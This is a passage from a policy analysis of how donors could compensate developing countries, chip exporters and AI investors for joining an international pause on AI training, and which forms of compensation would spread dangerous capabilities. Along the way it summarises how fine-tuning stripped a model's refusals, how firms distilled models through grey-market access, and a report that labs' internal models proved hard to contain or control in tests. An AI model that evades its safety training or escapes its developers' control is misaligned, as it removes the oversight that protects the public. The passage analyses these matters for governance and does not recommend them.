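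**A country with a software industry**, such as Kenya or Pakistan, would probably rank credits first while the donor has idle chips. Its developers already buy inference, so some of the credits would be worth as much as cash to them, and they could use much of the rest. Smaller businesses are interested too. Across the six developing countries in the World Bank's survey, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 employees had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. Some firms struggle to get the foreign currency, or a credit card that works abroad, to pay an American AI company. Credits would avoid this problem, although a government paid in dollars could also sell them to its firms.

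If chips are scarce, the credits cost the donor the full $100 million and cash is again the better option. The 80-cent figure could also be too high, because many firms say they don't know enough about AI to use it and might leave credits unspent. A pilot would settle this fairly cheaply by giving credits to a random sample of firms and counting how many credits they used.

This country may also lose less from a pause than it appears to. Call centres and back-office work employ many people in some developing countries, and stronger AI could take over more of that work. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, although some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive. If stronger AI would reduce outsourcing, a pause would protect some of the country's exports, and the country would need less compensation.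 Workers who had already lost their jobs to existing models would still prefer cash or retraining to cheaper AI.

**The large country with its own AI programme** would gain nothing extra from credits, because it would have bought more than the credits cover anyway. India is the clearest case, although the World Bank also counts it as lower-middle-income and it has an enormous software industry. According to Anthropic, India accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) reported that by March 2026 it was 98th, with 0.28 times the average use. Use could still grow a lot, but the government has allocated the largest part of its AI budget to domestic computing.

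A developing country would probably rank a guaranteed supply of chips first, because export rules or a cap on production could keep it from buying them at any price. It could still use the chips during a pause. If inspectors approved the run, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow it to train a model with 10 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens, assuming six operations per weight for each token. The Indian company Sarvam AI already trains its own models for local languages.

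If India could buy all the chips it wanted, cash would be as useful to it as hardware. Idle chips in its existing programme would also weaken the case for offering hardware instead of cash. India might value equal treatment more than chips or cash. It has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it rejects as unfair because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. India could raise the same objection to a pause in which American and Chinese inspectors approve its training runs, and giving it chips would not resolve that objection. In *From Divide to Delivery*, the Washington think tank CSIS argues that developing countries need influence over how AI is governed as well as access to computing.

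### Who inside the country would benefit

Different forms of compensation reach different people. A payment to the treasury may go to creditors, civil servants or new roads. Paying interest is useful if it prevents a default, but a family without electricity won't notice the benefit.

Cash payments to households can reach people who have never used a computer, but the money runs out quickly. At $1,000 per household, as in the Kenyan trial, $100 million would reach 100,000 households, or one in forty in a country of 20 million people with five to a household. The same sum divided among the whole population would come to $5 each. Donors would also need to identify the poorest people, and the World Bank warns that algorithms using mobile phone data in Bangladesh were not yet good enough to do this.

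Free model access would first reach people who have a phone, a connection and some education. Women would get less of it, since in low- and middle-income countries they are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone. Students would do better, since Anthropic (2026) found that people in the poorest countries use Claude for coursework more than people elsewhere do. These students are probably among the better-off in their countries, but some will become doctors and engineers there.

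A government might therefore prefer the form of compensation that does least for its poorest citizens. Whether a country agrees to pause depends on what its government values, so a donor that insists on paying households may need to offer the treasury something too. An elected government might value household payments more than this suggests, especially if an election is near and it can take credit for them.

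### Letting countries choose

A donor that doesn't know what a country wants can offer several forms of compensation that cost the donor the same. For $25 million it could offer

- $25 million in cash
- $100 million of inference credits at list price, if it has idle chips
- 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the 2025 price
- the salaries of 100 researchers for five years, at $50,000 a year each.

The donor has no financial reason to push any of the four options, and the country gives up three to get the fourth, so its choice is better evidence of what it values than a speech at the UN. The low-income country in the table would choose the cash over credits worth $10 million to it. Letting countries choose a mixture would reveal more, since a country might want some credits but not $100 million of them.

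Lenders have used a menu of this kind. In 1990, Mexico's bank creditors could swap their loans for bonds worth 35% less or for bonds that paid a lower interest rate, or they could keep the loans and lend more. Different banks chose different options, partly because their tax and accounting rules differed, so no single offer would have suited them all.

Keeping the costs equal would be difficult with AI credits, because their cost depends on which country takes them. The country with a software industry would most want the $100 million of credits, and providing them to that country would cost the donor $47.5 million. If every country chose from the same menu, the credits would go mostly to existing customers and the donor would overspend. The donor could offer those countries fewer credits, but it would have to estimate what they would have bought anyway, and they would have a reason to understate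 it.

A choice also shows only what the government wants. An official might pick chips for the prestige of a national data centre, or cash because it is easier to steal. Some officials would choose badly because they lack experience. The Center for Global Development notes that officials already worry about how to judge the quality of AI products, and that government technology projects suffered from inexperienced vendors and expensive lock-in long before AI. Letting countries switch each year would limit the damage. Each renewal would also give the donor better information than the first choice, because the country would by then have tried what it picked.

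Chips are also the obvious choice for a government that plans to cheat. A donor might remove them from the menu for that reason, but then it would never learn how much honest governments wanted them. A donor also learns from a menu only which offer a country likes best. A government can choose the cash over the credits and still think $25 million is too little for joining a pause.

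## What chip exporters and compute investors would value

Inference credits would be worth little to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands. Their hospitals and companies can already afford commercial AI, and in a pause these countries would lose income from selling the hardware. That income is also much larger than the value of the credits. At its November 2026 rate of chip exports, South Korea earns $100 million, the full list price of the credits in the earlier examples, in just over an hour. Compute investors need access even less, because they own the machines that run the models.

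Nobody knows how large these losses would be, since people would keep running existing models during a pause and might need many new chips to do it. But the form of payment matters whether the losses are large or small. Cash can arrive too late to save a factory, or go to a government when a private lender bore the loss.

### How much the exporters depend on AI hardware

Taiwan is the most exposed. Electronic parts, together with information, communication and audio-video products, made up 83% of its exports in October (EconoTimes, *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). Integrated circuits alone accounted for $31.2 billion, about a third of the total (何, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*, 2026).

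Chips made up 51.8% of South Korea's exports in November, according to *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record* (Hürriyet Daily News). AMRO (2026), which monitors East Asian economies, estimates that chipmaking and related businesses accounted for 7–8% of the country's GDP in 2025. About two-thirds of its chip exports are memory, which AI data centres need in huge quantities.

Japan depends much less on the chip industry. In October it exported ¥930 billion of chips and other electronic parts and ¥544 billion of chip-making equipment, according to 日本時事新聞's *10月の輸出11兆7688億円、輸入とともに過去最大 対米は自動車37％増、中国向けは半減* (2026). Together these made up about an eighth of its exports, less than cars did. The Dutch chip industry depends mainly on one company, ASML. Economists at the bank ING expect ASML to make up 1.6% of the Dutch economy this year, or 2.2% with its Dutch suppliers and investment, according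 to IO+'s *ASML puts the Netherlands ahead in Europe's tech race, ING says* (2026).

These figures include laptops, phone memory and other goods that a pause would not affect, so they overstate how much each country depends on AI. Some of the income is also recent. The International Monetary Fund found that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat its growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026)). South Korea's chip exports in November alone were more than a third of its total for 2025.

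Part of that increase comes from higher prices. 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, reports that the contract price of a standard memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November because demand exceeded supply and manufacturers were prioritizing the more profitable memory used for AI. AMRO warns that Korea's reliance on memory exposes it to pronounced booms and busts. If donors treated November 2026 as a normal month, they could compensate Korea for a boom that would have ended anyway.

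### Cash, purchase orders or new products

Cash is the obvious replacement for lost income, and these governments could easily pass it on to the companies and workers who need it. But the amount is hard to set beforehand. An exporter might lose a great deal or almost nothing, so a fixed payment will probably be far too small or far too large.

A guaranteed purchase order deals with that uncertainty, because the donor buys only what other customers do not, but it can be a very wasteful way to hand over money. Suppose a country's chip sales fall by $10 billion, and those chips would have cost $6 billion to make, so the country loses $4 billion of profit. A donor could restore that profit by ordering $10 billion of chips. But if the chips are worth only $3 billion to the donor, it has spent a net $7 billion to make up a loss that $4 billion in cash would have covered.

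Purchase orders are better than cash only when the chips are worth more to the donor than they cost to make. Unemployment narrows cash's advantage. If $2 billion of the production cost is wages for people who could not find other work, the country's actual loss from lower sales is $6 billion. Cash is still slightly cheaper in this example.

The quantities are also large. Taiwan received $114 billion of export orders in September, nearly 80% for electronics and information technology, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's September Export Orders Rise 62.4% to Record $114.21 Billion* (2026). A promise to cover even a tenth of those technology orders for a year could cost $110 billion. The donor would also be stockpiling AI chips, which is awkward when the agreement may cap their production.

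A better design might be cash payments that rise when sales fall. They would give the exporter the same insurance without anyone making unwanted chips. The payments would have to follow sales of AI hardware specifically, or the donor would also be paying for every ordinary slump in memory prices. Purchase orders still make sense for the first few months. EconoTimes reported in November that customers had already placed many of their orders with Taiwanese exporters for the first half of 2027. Governments could promise to take over any orders that customers cancelled because of a pause.

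Companies that make chip-making machines would lose sales even if chip orders held steady. Suppose chipmakers buy 30 machines a year, 10 to replace old ones and 20 to expand. If a pause holds chip output steady, they need only the 10 replacements, so machine orders fall by two-thirds. ASML and its Japanese counterparts would keep some income from servicing old machines, but they could lose a much larger share of their sales than TSMC or Samsung.

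NPO Radio 1's *Hoe belangrijk is ASML voor Nederland?* describes how Dutch national, provincial and regional authorities put €2.5 billion into improving the Eindhoven region so that ASML would stay. That is roughly €58,000 for each job in the Dutch chip industry, which employs just over 43,000 people according to *Dutch chip industry turnover doubles to €46bn in six years* (Gore-Langton, 2026). A Dutch government might therefore care less about cash compensation for lost tax revenue than about keeping ASML's engineers together until the pause ends.

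Help moving to other products would suit a long pause better than a short one. ING's economists compare ASML with Nokia, which shrank from close to 4% of the Finnish economy around 2000 to 0.5% by 2011, damaging Finland for years. They think the Netherlands is safer because ASML is smaller relative to the economy and the country has other strong industries, but Finland's experience suggests a country cannot quickly replace a company like this.

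South Korea's industry minister already wants to develop sources of growth beyond chips (The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026)). Foreign help with that would partly pay for things the government planned to do anyway, so to that extent it would be as good as cash. Korea could also move into other kinds of chip. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Semiconductor*, an American government guide for exporters, lists chip design, advanced packaging and materials among the country's weaker areas and describes those gaps as opportunities for American companies. The United States would be reluctant to help Korea develop these areas if its own firms hoped to sell Korea the same things, and cash would avoid that conflict.

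### Why security might matter more to Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but deliberately leaves open whether it would defend the island. Many people think Taiwan's chip factories protect it, because other countries would suffer badly if a war stopped production. If a pause reduced the world's need for new AI chips, those countries would have a slightly weaker reason to defend Taiwan. Taiwan might also worry that the United States would make concessions at Taiwan's expense to get China's cooperation on the pause.

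Even a small increase in the risk of conquest could outweigh the lost sales. Suppose Taiwan's government thought conquest would be as bad as losing 20 years of national income. A pause that raised the chance of conquest by one percentage point would then be as bad as losing a fifth of a year's income, not counting lost sales. A large enough payment could equal that expected loss, but the government could not spend the money if Taiwan were conquered, so reducing the risk directly would be much more useful.

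A pause might also make Taiwan safer. While the United States and China are racing, each has some reason to seize TSMC's factories, or to destroy them so that the other can't use them. A pause would weaken that reason, and if Taiwan's leaders expected it to make Taiwan safer overall, they would need less compensation of any kind. They would still have reason to ask for a guarantee, because Taiwan would suffer if they were wrong.

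Washington could formally promise to defend Taiwan, but China might then refuse to join the pause, and China's participation matters more than Taiwan's. A promise from Beijing not to use force during the pause would be the most valuable thing Taiwan could receive, but Beijing is unlikely to give it because it regards Taiwan as an internal matter.

Smaller assurances look more achievable. The agreement could state that it does not affect existing arms sales, or let inspectors from a third country rather than China check Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan could join as a customs territory, as it did at the World Trade Organization, so that China would not be asked to treat it as a state.

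South Korea and Japan already have defence treaties with the United States, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. They might want the United States to reaffirm those commitments, but a new security guarantee would add little.

### Whether supplier states would hold out for more

Scott Alexander's summary of Plan A treats other countries' consent as optional for the two superpowers. Dave Friedman thinks this is a serious mistake in his July 2026 newsletter post, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage, and Friedman expects them to bargain over "sovereignty, technological access, exemptions, security guarantees, and industrial rents". Industrial rents are the unusually high profits a company earns when nobody else can make its product.

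Some of these demands would cost donors no money but could damage the pause. For example, South Korea might ask to exempt memory from any cap on chip production, or the Netherlands might want to sell chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. Cash may be better than these concessions, even when it looks more expensive. The AI Futures Project's scenario leaves some room for such pressure, because countries ban training methods that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe, and a country that makes something no other country can make has more clout than its size suggests.

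The usual reply is that these countries depend too heavily on the United States and China to refuse, and the trade figures support this. From January to October, the United States took 31.7% of Taiwan's exports, while mainland China and Hong Kong took 23.8%. The two powers bought about 47% of South Korea's exports in November and 35% of Japan's in October. The United States already restricts sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China, and ASML needs American parts. A supplier can normally turn to one power when the other makes demands, but it could not do so if both demanded the same thing.

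Recent trade deals reflect this dependence. Taiwan agreed to help increase chip production in America in return for lower tariffs (Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Hit Record High in November*). South Korea committed to invest $350 billion alongside an agreement to cap American tariffs on its goods at 15% (Kaohoon International's *South Korea’s Exports Surge in November amidst Strong Chip and Auto Demand*).

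But both countries got something for agreeing. The deals are evidence that dependent states accept hard terms but bargain first. The superpowers would also need the suppliers' continued cooperation, because inspectors would have to see factory records and follow shipments, and a resentful government could make that slow and unreliable while technically complying. Friedman is probably right that the suppliers would bargain, although their dependence should keep the compensation well below the value of their lost sales.

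### What different investors stand to lose

The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion this year. If a pause led them to spend a quarter less next year, they would keep about $168 billion, and the loss would fall mostly on the companies that had hoped to sell them chips, memory and buildings. A government could reasonably tax some of that saving to compensate exporters.

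Investors lose on what they have already built or promised to pay for, and their losses take different forms.

| Investor | What a pause could cost it | Compensation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owners, such as cloud companies | Lower income if computing becomes plentiful | Long-term contracts to buy inference |
| Data-centre builders | Money spent on sites that nobody now needs | A lump sum for cancelled work |
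| Lenders | Loans that borrowers can't repay | A loan guarantee |
| AI companies | Growth from better models; bills for computing they had planned to use for training | Help with those bills, or release from them |
| State funds | Lower share prices and a smaller national AI industry | Contracts for data centres at home |

A government that treated these as five separate claims could pay for the same loss several times. Suppose an AI company has agreed to rent $10 billion of computing a year, and after a pause begins it can pay only $7 billion. The company and the chip owner each claim the missing $3 billion. The owner then falls $1 billion behind on its debts, and its lender claims that $1 billion. The claims add up to $7 billion, but a single payment of $3 billion to the AI company, on condition that it pays its rent, would settle all of them.

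Gulf states are a special case because they have plenty of money and have been offering it, along with energy, to AI developers. The United Arab Emirates and the United States top the Carnegie ranking of places to build data centres, mainly because large projects there start running soonest. Carnegie estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is worse than doubling its electricity price. A pause that left computing plentiful would make a fast start less valuable, and the Emirates would lose much of their advantage. A Gulf government that wants a lasting place in the AI industry would probably prefer customers for its data centres to cash compensation for the fall in the value of its shares.

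### Lump sums, loan guarantees and contracts

A lump sum works best for costs that an accountant can verify, such as a half-finished building. The Carnegie estimate gives a rough starting point for finished buildings that stand unused. If a one-gigawatt centre loses money at the same rate as the smaller one, a year's delay would cost it about $5 billion. Profits that an AI company expected from a model it never trained are much harder to verify. The company has an incentive to estimate them generously, and few legislatures would pay based on its estimate.

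Lump sums would also need a cut-off date like the ozone fund's, and governments would have to set it before discussing compensation in public.

The government pays nothing on a loan guarantee until the borrower defaults, but the expected cost can still be large. Suppose a bank has lent $20 billion for a data centre and would lose half of it in a default. If a pause raises the chance of default from 2% to 20%, the bank's expected loss rises from $200 million to $2 billion. A guarantee shifts that loss to the government, so it costs the government $2 billion on average, whatever the budget records in the first year. Defaults would also tend to happen at the same time, because one pause affects every data centre. A government that had guaranteed ten such loans might have to pay $100 billion at once.

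Loan guarantees protect lenders and do little for shareholders. That may be the right priority, since shareholders accepted the risk in return for a chance of large profits, while widespread defaults could hurt banks and pension savers who had no such chance. But a loan guarantee is unlikely to win over an AI company that opposes the pause.

A long-term contract to buy inference benefits more parties. The data-centre owner has a reliable customer, its lender gets repaid, and the government receives something it can use. The main risk is the price. If inference became 7% cheaper each year, a government that had agreed to a fixed price for ten years would be paying about twice the market rate by the end. It might accept the excess as compensation, but it would not have chosen the amount. A contract that follows the market price, with a minimum just high enough to cover the owner's debts, would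 be easier to control.

### When buying inference helps two groups at once

If a government buys inference from data-centre owners and gives it to a poorer country, the country receives an in-kind benefit and the owners receive cash. One payment could compensate both, depending on what the country would do with the inference and whether the owners had other customers for their chips.

Let v be the value to the country of each dollar of inference at list price, and let u be the share of the purchased capacity that would otherwise stand idle. Running costs are 25 cents per dollar, as before. For each dollar the government spends at list price, the country gains v. The owners gain 75 cents on the idle part and nothing on the rest, which they would have sold anyway. The programme does more than separate cash payments to the two groups when

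v + 0.75u > 1

The table applies this to $100 million of inference for two of the countries in the earlier comparison.

| Recipient and state of the chips | Gain to the country | Gain to data-centre owners | Total for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a software industry; chips otherwise idle | $86 million | $52.5 million | $138.5 million |
| Country with a software industry; no idle chips | $86 million | Nothing | $86 million |
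| Low-income country with little electricity; chips otherwise idle | $10 million | $75 million | $85 million |

The owners gain only $52.5 million in the first case because the country would have bought $30 million of inference from them anyway. In the second case, the owners already had other buyers, though they may like the extra demand from the government, particularly if it pushes prices up. The last case is mostly a subsidy for data centres, and a poor country might reasonably object to calling it aid.

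Adding the two gains together makes sense only if the government meant to compensate the owners. If they were going to do well during the pause anyway, their $52.5 million is a cost to taxpayers that doesn't help the agreement. The government can reduce the owners' gain by paying less. If it pays $60 million instead of $100 million, their gain falls to $12.5 million, while the country with a software industry still gains $86 million.

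An auction would help a government find idle chips. Owners with nothing else to run would offer prices close to their running costs, while owners whose chips are fully booked would ask for the list price or not bid. But competition would drive down the winners' profit, so an auction suits a government that mainly wants cheap inference for poorer countries. A government that also owes owners compensation could set a minimum price and let only those with spare capacity bid. It would need to check their computing logs, because any owner could leave chips idle for a few weeks to qualify.

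The programme would have to be very large to matter to the industry. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre costs between about $4.7 billion and $8.5 billion a year, depending on how long its equipment lasts. Buying $10 billion of inference a year would therefore cover the full costs of one or two such centres. That annual spending would be ten times the Multilateral Fund's total budget for 2024 to 2026. It could matter to a few owners, perhaps including the owner of a Gulf campus that served customers in Africa and South Asia, but most investors would still depend on ordinary customers.

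Chip exporters would gain almost nothing at first, since chips freed by the pause could do the contracted work. They would start to benefit after a few years, as those chips wore out and their owners needed replacements to fulfil the contracts.

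## Which forms of compensation would spread dangerous capabilities

A country that receives free inference could use it to run a health service, but a company there could also use it to copy the model. Every form of compensation has some use that the donor would regret, but the forms differ in how much harm they make possible and whether the donor can stop it afterwards.

### From cash to training methods

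Compensation can lead to harm in four main ways. A recipient might use a model to do damage (misuse), for example to plan a cyberattack, or train a weaker model on its answers (distillation). It might also use computing for training that the pause forbids, or resell what it received to someone the donor would never have supplied. The table orders the forms of compensation from least to most dangerous, assuming the pause controls who can buy or rent chips.

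| Form | Main route to harm | What the donor can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Buying chips or computing outside the controls | Instalments it has not yet paid |
| Finished application | Misuse, one conversation at a time | All future use |
| Programming interface (API) | Misuse on a large scale; distillation | Future use, but not answers that users have saved |
| Fine-tuning access | Training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests | The altered model, if it stays on the donor's computers |
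| Raw cloud computing | Unauthorised training; renting to others | Future use, but not a model that the user has trained and downloaded |
| Chips | Unauthorised training; resale; running stolen models | The chips, if the recipient gives them up or the maker can switch them off |
| Model weights | Misuse with no owner watching; unlimited copying | Nothing |
| Training methods | Stronger models from the same number of chips | Nothing |

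Without chip controls, cash would rank alongside chips, because it could buy them. The ranking also assumes that the donor is choosing between ways of sharing the same model. API access to a model that could design a dangerous virus would be more dangerous than the weights of a model that couldn't. Sharing weights that anyone can already download adds no danger.

Fine-tuning access is riskier than ordinary API access because fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital adapting a model to its own records might accidentally make it less safe.

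Chips are easier to control than weights or methods, but mainly before they are delivered. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that a supplier can refuse to hand over hardware, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, rates regaining track of existing chips as "difficult", and undoing either the release of a catastrophically dangerous model or progress in training methods as "almost impossible". The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

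Training methods come last because sharing them weakens the pause. Sharing weights spreads only what a model can do today, while a better method lets anyone train more capable models without exceeding the limit. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even the low end is slightly faster than Egan's figure of a halving every eight months.

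### What 1,000 donated chips could do

Nvidia's H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice a training run might achieve 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data from one another. That leaves about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, so 1,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

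10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside inspected sites, would need about five years. (The earlier figure of two years assumed that the chips ran at full speed.)

| Size of training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 500 years | 8 years |

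These times assume that the chips sit in one place with fast connections and never break down. The recipient would also need training data and skilled engineers. It would have to hide the work too, even though 1,000 chips and their cooling use more than a megawatt of electricity.

At the 2025 price, 1,000 chips cost about $31 million, so a fairly small gift could let the recipient break the limit within a month. But training a frontier model on those chips would take too long to be useful, as the last row of the table suggests. The chips would be much more dangerous if one buyer collected them from many recipients. If 50 countries each sold their 1,000 chips to the same buyer, that buyer could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days.

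Splitting a gift into groups of 16 chips would help only if the groups could not work together. Researchers are developing ways to train one model across many sites, and Barnett warns that this could defeat a rule that inspects only large clusters. Sastry and colleagues write that some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little computing power. A tool for designing toxins might therefore stay far below any limit that a pause sets for general-purpose models.

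### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and hid their location behind a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

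Inference credits would make it cheap to train an open model on Fable's answers. At Fable's price of $50 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000, or 0.5% of a $100 million allowance. Training an open model with 70 billion weights on those answers would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming six operations per weight for each token. Sixteen H100s could do that in about eight days. This is 4% of the computing that MIRI's draft allows for further training of an existing model, so the pause's limits on computing would not prevent it.

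A distilled model usually learns the skills its makers ask the stronger model to demonstrate, and it doesn't push the frontier forward. Distillation is therefore a smaller problem than secret training for someone who mainly fears superintelligence. But it creates a serious risk of misuse, because the copy runs on a computer where the stronger model's owner can't check requests or cut off users.

It is uncertain how much distillation helped the Chinese companies. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call it the core of the companies' strategy, but they did not publish the records behind that claim, and some of their dates look wrong. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had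 narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had admitted distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The United States and China would have to lead any serious pause, but they disagree on whether distilling a model through its API is theft. A promise of model access would therefore need to define forbidden copying, because the two governments would interpret a ban on "misuse" alone differently.

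### What the United States and China now restrict

American controls on chip exports used to let a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips rent them in another country. BIS (2026), the agency that runs US export controls, says a rule it released in November is meant to stop this. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or several other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

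KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates the threshold to about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. The rule could slow a frontier laboratory, but a pause with MIRI's limits would need a much lower threshold.

According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. KIberblick adds that Kimi K4 might then not arrive until mid-2027. Insiders made these forecasts within days of the rule, so they are weak evidence of its eventual effect. If they are right, withdrawing rented chips would delay a determined company but not stop it. Moonshot would also keep every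 model it had already trained on those chips.

A compensation package could have the same gap. Suppose a donor pays for a data centre in Malaysia and the local operator has spare capacity. A laboratory that cannot get chips elsewhere may offer the best price for that capacity. The donor would need a say over who rents the machines as well as who owns them.

Some recipients might see this as coercion. Dennis and colleagues describe a case in which leading states put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax those controls in return for an agreement that mostly protects their own lead. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on. If the United States later offered those countries licences as compensation for joining a pause, they could fairly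 reply that they had not needed a licence to buy the chips before November 2026.

China took a different approach in October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, an application or an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. This mostly matches the ranking above, because it leaves access unrestricted and controls copies. The American rule matches it less well because, according to Morrison Foerster, it also removed an export category for model weights. That category came from a January 2025 regulation that the government had already said it would not enforce.

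### Models too dangerous to promise

The strongest models when a pause begins may be too dangerous to share. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think it is safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

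These are the views of unnamed staff, and the companies have not published the tests. But given the report, "guaranteed access to existing models" is ambiguous. A donor that promised the best existing model could have to provide one that its owner considers unsafe to release. A contract could avoid this by naming publicly released models, and it could add an internal model later if outside testers found it safe. The companies might keep using their internal models during the pause, in which case recipients would be compensated with weaker models than the companies use themselves.

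Such models would also make donated chips more dangerous. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it. If someone stole the weights, an uninspected cluster of 16 chips could be enough to use them. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. A country that accepts chips under light rules might later have to put all of them under inspection.

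### Why new data centres matter more late in a pause

A pause on training does not automatically stop data centre construction, so a government that cheats in the third year could have far more computing power than it had in the first. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time the extra computing would save. In the main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause. If the follower secretly restarts at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs more than six because about 80% of its earlier progress came from learning what the leader had done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

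Gan assumes that each country's computing doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing, so research speed doubles every year. The follower needs 8.6 months if it restarts after one year of the pause but only 5.7 months if it restarts after two, even though neither country's models have improved in the meantime.

For two countries that start level, the paper gives a formula. If a secret project would take Δ months when it begins with the pause, then beginning d months later it takes

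τ = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

months, where γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed. With speed doubling yearly, a 12-month project takes 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 after two. If computing doubled once a year instead of twice, the same formula gives 6.5 months after two years.

A shorter project gives inspectors less time to find it. In Gan's main example, a monitoring system that would take 31 months on average to discover cheating is good enough at the start, because a one-in-three chance of being caught in time makes cheating not worth the risk. After two years, the average would have to fall to 15 months. But the two countries gain too little from the pause to justify a system that averages less than 18 months, so the agreement stops being worthwhile for them after about 19 months. Those dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the project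 would get shorter under any payoffs as long as the cheater's computing keeps growing.

This is a reason to prefer inference on existing chips over new data centres, although Gan does not discuss compensation. A new data centre adds to the computing available for cheating if its owner or a tenant might join a secret project, whereas credits for chips already in place do not. The danger depends heavily on the data centre's size. Under the square-root assumption, raising a country's computing by 10% speeds up its research by only about 5%. A small data centre for a country with no AI laboratory would add little danger, but a five-gigawatt campus like the one planned in Abu Dhabi could add considerably more.

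More sites may also cost more to inspect. In the same example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement impossible from the start, and halving it lets the agreement last almost 32 months. Donors who want to give hardware could therefore put it in a few shared data centres and replace old chips with machines of the same total computing power.

### What nuclear aid did

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans new nuclear-armed states, and its members also promise to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and also runs aid projects, many of them in medicine and farming.

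Aid intended for peaceful use can contribute to a weapon. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s on the understanding that India would use it peacefully, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. About 80% of the countries that started weapons programmes had received civilian help first. The four exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was available. Fuhrmann also found that recipients were more likely than others to begin a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat.

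The effect looks smaller when measured per agreement. If the four exceptions are 20% of the countries that started weapons programmes, about 16 recipients started one. Even if help had caused all 16, that would be roughly one weapons programme for every 125 agreements.

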